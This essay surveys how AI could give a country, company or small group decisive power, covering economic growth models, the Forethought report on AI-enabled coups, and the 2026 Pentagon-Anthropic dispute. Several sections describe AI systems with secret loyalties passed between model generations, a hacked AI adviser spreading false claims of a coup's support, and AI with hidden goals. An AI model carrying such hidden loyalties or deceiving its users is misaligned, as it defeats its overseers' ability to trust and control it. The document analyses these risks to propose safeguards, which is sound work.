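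The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, far more than any company could buy. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion worth and has nine months left to expand it. If this capital could build a copy of itself every month, nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. A doubling every two months would leave the company with about $23 trillion of capital, while a doubling every year would leave it with less than $2 trillion. Davidson estimates that the doubling time just after AGI would be about a year. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Given his estimate, Davidson bet against the company. He also expected its government to step in, since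 so much industrial capacity could be turned to military use.

He later corrected this, saying the company would have until the end of the burst of software progress that followed AGI to reach monthly doublings, rather than needing them as soon as it had AGI. Its AI would be far more capable by then, so he now finds very fast doubling more plausible. He did not change his overall verdict that a company could conceivably outgrow the world but probably would not. A company can refuse any sale that would help others copy its technology, which gives it an advantage over a government, which has to stop thousands of separate businesses from making such sales.

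### How resources in space could make a lead permanent

A lead that comes from better technology may not last, because the leader will eventually run out of things to discover and the others will catch up. Davidson thinks resources in space could make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country produced 90 percent of world output because of its technology, and used that position to claim 90 percent of the energy and materials in the solar system, other countries would have only a tenth of those resources even after they matched its technology. *How to make the future better*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives the same reason for wanting rules about space, and adds that a company could gain this advantage too.

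It is less clear that a country could become dominant by going to space. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, particularly if its rivals understood what was at stake. It would get more if the first to arrive could keep others out, but Davidson leaves open whether that is possible. A commenter on another forum post, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, guesses that Earth has enough room for growth to decide the contest before anyone goes to space.

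### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Davidson treats an economy as a single quantity. Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), distinguishes between the quality of a country's AI, how widely its economy uses AI, and how much hardware the country has to run it. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback among these three factors widens its lead faster than the follower can close it by copying and investing.

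The model has two blocs and follows the gaps between them, measured in logarithms. The gap in AI quality is x, the gap in deployment (how widely AI is at work in the economy) is z, and the gap in hardware is h:

dx/dt = φ + λx x + β min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ x + λz z − τ max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ y + λh h

The symbols φ, ξ and ψ stand for the leader's temporary head start. Better AI encourages wider deployment (ρ), and wider deployment produces experience that improves the AI (β). The income gap (y) pays for more hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ). Income depends on AI quality, deployment and ordinary capital per worker.

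Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. If λx is −0.14, copying halves the gap in AI quality about every five years. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough that the gap grows faster as it gets larger, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

There are four cases, depending on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity:

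| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | AI quality and deployment can drive each other upward | Scarcity slows the leader, unless its income buys hardware fast enough |
| Slow investment | The same feedback operates, but incomes diverge later | Income, hardware and learning can reinforce one another gradually |

A lead can widen in this model without an intelligence explosion. When hardware is plentiful, the lead widens if βρ is greater than λxλz, meaning that learning from use outpaces copying and catch-up. For instance, if both λs are −0.2, their product is 0.04, so it is enough for β and ρ to each exceed 0.2. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead spend its extra income on chips and data centres, learn from the additional use, and earn more. The shortage protects the leader because the follower can't afford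 to keep up.

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow investment, and each lasted 20 simulated years. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, and the share in which the two blocs were converging.

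| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment | Converging, fast investment | Converging, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% | 20.4% | 23.6% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% | 20.2% | 22.2% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% | 21.6% | 20.2% |

To open a hundredfold gap in 20 years, starting from equality, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but had not reached that size, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how often the blocs converged.

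These percentages depend on the range of λx that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities for the real world. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs had a positive λx, which means they assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, 80 got there through reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 through the flywheel alone. Roughly three quarters of the runs with an intelligence explosion ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others. The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess about diffusion, since Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up would not reach the follower.

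In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma estimates a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs reached that gap in three years.

### What the follower could do about it

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and tested whether the follower could have prevented the gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to computing power and supply chains to slow its research and expansion. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The figures are the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

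| Policy and situation | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, intelligence explosion | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Denial, no intelligence explosion | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, no intelligence explosion | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Strong denial worked more often against an intelligence explosion when the follower acted earlier, succeeding about 25 percent of the time if it began while the gap was still small. Sytsma concludes that a follower's timing may matter more than how forcefully it acts. The evidence for this is uneven, because strong denial worked almost as well somewhat later when there was no intelligence explosion.

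Denial also fails against an intelligence explosion partly because of how Sytsma set up the test. Even the strong version of denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the positive values in the simulation average about 0.25. A policy that did much more damage to the leader's research, such as the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, might work better. The results for runs without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 cases.

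The model simplifies a good deal. It has only two blocs, so neither can court neutral countries or lose allies. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, but shows that relaxing this assumption would change the timing without ruling out dominance. In the model, AI does what its operators want, so nobody loses control of it. The strength of copying also stays the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers copied more as they fell further behind, some of the runaway gaps would level off at a very large but finite size.

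### Comparing the two models

Davidson and Sytsma agree that a modest lead could become overwhelming and that diffusion is the main thing that might prevent it. For Davidson, diffusion depends on choices by governments and companies, such as whether to let an American company sell its AI in Germany. In Sytsma's RAND model, it is a number fixed at the start of each run, and the blocs do not trade goods with each other. Davidson's threshold of half of world output therefore has no equivalent in the RAND model, where even a smaller economy could pull away if its feedback were strong enough. This makes Davidson's essay more useful for thinking about alliances, while the RAND model is more useful for understanding how a country could fall behind for lack of data centres even if it could copy every new AI system.

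Neither model shows how a country would turn wealth into domination, and Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the ability to compel others. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, compared with a hundredfold gap in the simulations, yet the United States cannot dictate to North Korea. A richer country might gain that ability by also getting ahead in technology. In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought suggests that twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Even with that lead, a country would still have to overcome a nuclear-armed rival's deterrent.

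### Economists who expect slower growth

Most economists expect far slower growth than these models produce. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public about American economic growth. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5 percent a year. When asked to imagine that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists still expected only 3.5 percent. If the United States grew at 3.5 percent for 20 years and everyone else at 2.5 percent, its share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 29 percent.

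The economists pointed to the long delays before businesses adopt new technologies, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the record of earlier inventions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026. AI has advanced quickly since then, but that alone may not change many minds, because Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

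The most developed argument for slow growth concerns "weak links", the steps in production that hold back all the others. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that automation has helped in the past mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. But the tasks people still do limit the gains. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, and on this view even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

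How long that will take is very uncertain. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites calculations by Jones and Tonetti, which suggest that AI might raise output by just 4 percent by 2040 and that explosive growth would perhaps be detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Binder's yearly doubling is faster still, but it describes an economy that has already automated everything, so it doesn't contradict Jones about the years before that.

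Weak links would also affect how the gains are divided, because whoever controls a step in production can charge a high price for it while it remains hard to automate. A country with the best AI might then have to share much of its new wealth with companies like ASML, and would find it harder to outgrow those companies' home countries economically.

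## How few people could hold power, and how the candidates compare

People in a country that gained a decisive strategic advantage would still disagree about how to use it. Their disagreement would matter less as power became more concentrated, meaning that fewer people had to consent or cooperate before a decision could bind everyone.

A dictator may make decisions alone but needs soldiers, officials and workers to carry them out. No single soldier is indispensable, so the number of people needed to hold power is the size of the smallest group that could impose its will on everyone else. Even in a dictatorship, that group has usually had to include many thousands of people. AI that could do their jobs might shrink it to a handful, or to one.

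### Why rulers have needed other people

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to seize the National Assembly. Lawmakers helped block them, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, and the attempt soon failed. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison. The judge found that he had meant to arrest politicians and establish unchecked power for a "considerable" time, CBS News reported. The court also convicted five former military and police officials who had helped enforce the decree, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The risk of prison for obeying such orders gives people a reason to hesitate even if they have no moral objection, but it cannot deter a robot.

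In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how soldiers choose sides in a coup, drawing on data from 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Officers in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'. The plotters' main task is therefore to make victory look certain. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that the army has already joined them. Generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they have more control over what other officers hear.

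This is how a minority can win. In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a tenth of an army storming the main buildings and claiming general support. The other nine tenths may prefer the old government, but none of them can safely find out whether the rest agree. A stronger side can also lose. The men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 had more force than their opponents, but they called off the attack on parliament because they came to doubt that their troops would obey.

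Orbach (2017) argues in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight case studies in Singh's book come from Ghana, and its data begin only in 1950. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a television station, as Singh would have advised, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases show that soldiers care about legitimacy as well as who will win. Whichever motive drives them, a coup fails if enough armed people refuse to take part.

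Fully autonomous forces could remove the check that human soldiers place on their commanders. Machines built to obey one commander would not need to guess what other units were going to do, and they would not refuse to drive a tank through a crowd, as a human crew might. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that no single hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe today because officers and soldiers sometimes use their own judgement. Without them, one person at the top, or one intruder, could turn a decisive share of the force to their own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a cyberattack on an automated army could let the attacker take control of it, whereas older forms of attack could only destroy it.

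Rulers need civilians as well as soldiers. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. AI workers could keep the economy and the civil service running through a strike. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, as is already true of some oil-rich governments.

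### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could take over a country, including an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can operate robots in place of soldiers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Elected leaders have had more success with what scholars call an executive coup, in which they remove the checks on their own power one at a time, and Davidson's main example is Venezuela.

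The report identifies three risk factors. Different people are in a position to exploit each of them.

| Risk factor | Company head | Head of state | Military official |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Could have AI engineers do what human staff would refuse | Could demand obedience as commander-in-chief | Could misuse the AI forces under their command |
| AI secretly loyal to someone | Best placed, through control of development | Could try, but could usually ask openly | Would need access to the AI's development |
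| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Has it by default | Could demand it, or centralise AI development | Could get it through a security clearance |

### AI that obeys one leader

A head of state could openly ask for loyal AI forces. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Davidson told Filan that American law might even allow robots that simply obey the president. The framers of the Constitution plainly intended the army to be loyal to the law, but they made no provision for an army of machines.

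A plotter would need only part of a robot army to be loyal. Davidson thinks 10 percent might be enough if the other 90 percent had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. So robots that stayed out of politics could let a coup succeed, and some of them would have to resist to stop it.

Forethought recommends training military AI to refuse illegal orders and dividing command so that no one person controls enough machines to stage a coup. Each junior officer could command a small group of robots, so a general would need human subordinates to move a large force. Orders could also require approval from several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto them. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that a country could ban its autonomous weapons from firing on its own citizens and rely on human troops to respond to any uprising. For civilian agencies, it recommends a rule against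 government AI serving a party or an official's private interests.

Heads of state have little reason to want most of these safeguards. Torges compares the problem to nuclear weapons, which also put overwhelming force under a few people's control. Nuclear states use codes to authenticate orders, and they limit how much of the force one compromised post can reach. Commanders like these measures because they protect the commanders' own control. They tend to resist safeguards such as requiring a second person's consent, because these limit what they can order. Only this second kind of safeguard would stop a coup by the commander, but the commander usually has to agree to that safeguard first.

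Refusing illegal orders also requires someone to decide what the law means in practice. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, points out that this decision becomes critical once AI acts on it, and that legal orders can still concentrate power. The developers could train a robot army to follow the courts, but if it deferred to them completely, the judges could stage a coup, whereas human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government.

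Filan raised the opposite worry, that such an army could make a country too stable. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, and law-abiding machines would have helped Britain put it down. Davidson agreed that this was a real drawback. He added that no choice is neutral, because the design of any automated army will determine, deliberately or not, whom it supports in a crisis.

### AI with a secret loyalty

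An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the army or agency that used it while serving somebody else. Foreign governments and senior employees might try to create one, but Forethought considers company leaders the greatest danger. Many people work on each major model today, and some of them would probably notice a secret loyalty. If AI took over that work, few people might be left to notice, and each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next. The armed forces might then acquire AI systems with that loyalty through ordinary purchasing.

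The proposed safeguards are independent audits, with access to the model and its training data, and a division of work that prevents any executive from altering a model alone. Armies should also buy from several suppliers. That helps only if the suppliers are independent, since ten weapons makers that all used the same company's AI to design their products could share the same hidden flaw. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI had the power to shut the robot down.

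A company head would face difficulties that a president would not. The secret would have to stay hidden as testing improved, and Davidson imagines somebody discovering it five years later in a stored copy of the model. He also expects a modern army to use hundreds of different AI systems, which contractors would check, and doubts that one company could be sure of controlling them all.

Filan suggested another deterrent. A company head who knows that an AI can hide its loyalties should worry that it secretly has its own goals, and that a coup would put the AI in power instead of them. Davidson was not convinced, because a company might have much better tests than outsiders and trust the results. But he accepted that a company worried about hidden goals would be slower to put its AI into the armed forces. The deterrent therefore works best on cautious leaders, who are probably not the most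 likely to attempt a coup.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Arms manufacturers already make enough weapons to fight a war, yet Davidson knows of none that has used them to stage a coup. He says this is because they have no soldiers of their own and would have to conspire with each other. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, that company would not need to conspire with the others.

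Forethought estimates that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such systems by 2030, if AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. A few people with sole use of that workforce could hack into automated forces, build weapons in automated factories, or get better political advice than all their opponents combined. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually start using it for their own ends.

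Exclusive access could also make the bluff in Singh's account much easier. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the army relies on the same AI adviser. A few officers with clearance to use the best hacking tools break into it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. These officers would control the source their colleagues trusted most, while the plotters in Turkey had only one of many television channels.

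The main proposed safeguard is to share access. Strategic advice would be as widely available as possible, the people who defend critical systems would get hacking tools first, and several branches of government would supervise weapons design. Company employees and outside auditors would get the same AI research tools as the executives. Sharing adds risk, because each additional person with a dangerous tool is another person from whom a terrorist or foreign spy might get it. The proposal is to take some of that risk to avoid giving one person sole access.

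They also advise against merging the leading companies into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary. A single project would have no equals to check its work. Davidson told Filan that a carefully designed one could be safer than the present situation, in which very little restrains company heads or a president who makes demands on them. He would still prefer several companies under strict regulation.

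A powerful leader might remove these safeguards. Forethought answers that some of them, such as contract terms, can't be changed without another party's consent, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. Both are good reasons to act early. Forethought also hopes that leaders will support safeguards because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. This is less persuasive, because the heads of the leading companies and governments can already see that they are likely candidates.

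### Amodei's ranking

Amodei shares the fear that AI will make human cooperation unnecessary. Autocrats now depend on people who often have limits on how inhumane they will be, and AI would have no such limits. In democracies, he mainly fears that too few people will have "fingers on the button" of a drone army. He ranks the actors that worry him by their access to AI, their existing political power, and any history of repression.

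| Rank | Actor | Why it worries Amodei | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | Second only to the US in AI; autocratic, with a high-tech surveillance state | Shortage of advanced chips |
| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few people that officials could get around legal safeguards | Laws against turning the army and spies on citizens, though some are eroding |
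| 3 | Non-democratic countries with large data centres | Could seize the data centres and the AI running in them | Cannot build leading models themselves |
| 4 | AI companies | Have the models, the expertise and influence over a great many users | Lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies he ranks last, and admits that the subject is "somewhat awkward" for him. The ranking also fits Anthropic's campaign to restrict chip sales to China. Neither fact makes the ranking wrong, and he does ask for close scrutiny of companies. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, manipulate public opinion through their products, or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accounting for it.

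The companies would come first if Amodei ranked the actors only by access to AI. His order for the last two is particularly hard to justify on that basis, because a government that seized a data centre would have its chips and perhaps a copy of a model, while the company would still have its researchers and its next model. He must be giving more weight to what a government already has, such as police, prisons and the authority to use them.

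### Why the coup report points elsewhere

In their Forethought paper, Davidson and his coauthors name the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup, but don't rank them. All three could be American. Amodei compares whole countries and companies, partly by how repressive they already are. Davidson and his coauthors look at individuals inside them, and ask which individuals have access to the AI and who could stop them. Amodei's ranking includes a president planning an executive coup only as part of a democracy, and Amodei wants to arm democracies against autocracies.

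The two accounts differ less on China than they seem to. Davidson told Filan that the leaders of China and Russia are in a very strong position to take complete control because they have already removed most of the checks on their power. He would hardly call it a coup, since it might only cement the existing system. But even an autocrat needs a great many soldiers and officials, and would need far fewer with loyal AI, a change that counting coups would miss. A ranking based partly on past repression can instead underrate a democracy where power is still widely shared and could become much more concentrated.

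Davidson still thinks the United States is the most important case. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup there at about 10 percent, a figure he calls "very made up". He assumed a coup would need a couple of steps, each with perhaps a 40 percent chance, then wondered whether the estimate should be higher because a coup could come from either a company or a president. A US coup could also affect other countries, because a dictator could override the commercial competition and ties to allies that would otherwise spread the gains from AI abroad.

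nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts numbers on the different routes. The essay gives a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two likeliest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that rely on a company leader come to only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it.

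These figures come largely from intuition, but the reasoning behind them supports Amodei's decision to rank governments above companies. It also shows a gap in his ranking, which treats democracies and companies as separate threats. An alliance between a president and an AI company could be more dangerous than either alone, because it would combine the president's legal authority with the company's AI.

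### Whether competition would keep power dispersed

If several companies have equally good AI, and everyone can use it, a small group will find it hard to overpower the rest. Forethought accepts this, but expects the number of leading companies to fall as costs rise and as AI speeds up the leader's research. Companies also use their best models for months before releasing them, and during an intelligence explosion those months could bring years' worth of ordinary progress. Competition between companies doesn't give more people within each company access to its models.

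Competition is a better defence against company heads than against heads of state. Two companies of similar strength could audit each other's systems, and neither could count on controlling the whole army. But a president with loyal robots would not need better AI than anyone else. Opponents could use a rival model to plan their resistance, but they couldn't install it in the government's weapons. Amodei similarly points out that several autocracies with equally strong AI might be unable to conquer one another but still able to crush all opposition at home.

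A more basic objection is that such coups would be too difficult. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing power by military force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. The paper is about AI that has escaped human control and would have to acquire an army from nothing. A company head would be in a similar position, but a head of state already has an army and the right to give it orders.

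### Whether leaders could misuse the safeguards

A president who feared a coup by an AI company could put political allies in charge of supervising it. This would officially be meant to prevent a seizure of power, but it might give the president the access that the company head used to have. That fear could tempt even a president with no plans for a coup to do this. Davidson describes the same method in ordinary executive coups, where leaders fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists.

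Under the definition of power concentration, a safeguard disperses power only if it adds someone who can refuse and whom the leader cannot easily replace. An inspector whom the president can dismiss doesn't qualify. Legislators from opposing parties usually do, and Forethought wants several from each major party to be told what the strongest systems can do. Forethought also recommends contracts that let companies and the government veto each other's most dangerous projects. Those vetoes would offer little protection if the president and the company head were working together.

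## Whether a company or its own government would end up in control

A president and the head of an AI company may be rivals. The company would have the technology and the people who understand it, while the government would have the army, the courts and the power to tax. If AI brought a decisive strategic advantage within one country's reach, the struggle between the company and the government would determine which of them held it.

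### Why a company might keep control

A government that buys an AI model can't see how it works. In July 2026, Justice Department lawyers told a court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). The buyer therefore has to trust the supplier and go back to it for the next version. Companies also learn first what a new model can do. The US government heard about certain weaknesses in cryptography from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had found them.

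Public research cannot match the companies' spending. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, almost nine times the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities.

The founders of OpenAI worried about this kind of power before they had a product. In June 2015 Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk a laboratory whose technology would belong to a foundation and be used for "the good of the world". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Two years later the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, replied that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". He noted that Musk feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind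 would create one, and said it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made these messages public in 2024. Later filings added Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote about getting free of Musk and wondered what would make him a billion dollars. The notes make the founders' motives look more mixed, but the founders still treated one person's control of AGI as a practical danger when writing privately. In his message, though, Sutskever was writing about which founder would control the company, and he didn't consider whether a government would let any of them keep control.

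### Why a government might take it from them

A company would have to develop its advantage while subject to its government's laws. It can't hide data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Police can arrest its staff, courts can freeze its money, and intelligence agencies can watch its communications. The company can't stop any of this until its AI is good enough to protect it. This vulnerability is the main reason nonplus thinks a company leader is unlikely to end up in control.

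American presidents already have some of the legal tools. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make companies fill defence orders ahead of other work. But courts set limits on such powers. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it.

Taking over an AI company is also easier than running one. Soldiers could seize the weights in an afternoon, but the researchers might resign, leaving the government with a model that was going out of date. The need for researchers would stop protecting the company once AI did the research, because the government could use the seized model to develop the next one. A company is therefore most exposed to seizure around the time its lead starts to widen.

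### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, a leading AI company, fought publicly over the terms of military use of Claude, the company's AI model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow the armed forces "all lawful uses" of Claude.

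Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. A would-be dictator would also most want AI for these two jobs, since people may refuse to do them.

On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because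 Hegseth would be treating Claude as too dangerous for the Pentagon to use in one case and as essential to it in the other.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Venable, *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

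The formal notice followed on March 3. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The notice was far narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, thezvi thought the announcement would have been "corporate murder" if the government had carried it out as written. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

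### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that she permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures in her case. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but found that it had gone much further by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, which the First Amendment forbids.

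Lin's best evidence was the government's conduct. Its whole case rested on a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of the three measures had taken effect. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, telling the company "we are very close here", and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin thought officials would have done neither if they really feared sabotage.

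The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law on the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute about an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this dispute to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested that the dispute was a misunderstanding.

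The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that motive was irrelevant under this law. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" to cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

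The judges also disagreed about how much power Anthropic has over Claude once the military is using it. Lin found that it has almost none. The company had no technical means to enforce its contract's restrictions on military use, and it couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. The appeals judges answered that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Both points are correct. A company has little power over a model it has delivered but a great deal over the next one, which matters more the faster AI improves.

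Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20.

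### How much leverage the government had

The Pentagon could hurt Anthropic at once, while the courts took months to give final answers. Lin blocked the wider ban within six weeks. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, even though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". Almost seven months passed between Trump's order and the appeals court's eventual ruling. If AI research were running at ten times its old speed, it would make nearly six years of ordinary progress in that time, and the balance of power might have changed before the court ruled.

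The government still did not get what it had asked for. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, its weights and its researchers. Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, and he had less need to because other companies were ready to sell. If only one company had AI that could decide a war, the Pentagon would have to accept that company's terms or take the AI by force. The dispute is therefore better evidence about who controls a useful but replaceable product than about who would control a decisive strategic advantage.

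The government's dispute with Anthropic tests one of Forethought's hopes, that contracts would restrain a powerful leader because the other party has to consent to any change. Anthropic withheld its consent, and the government stopped using Anthropic. A supplier's refusal limits what a government can do with AI only if the other good suppliers also refuse, or if the law forbids what the supplier refused to allow.

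### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Four days after the appeals ruling, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

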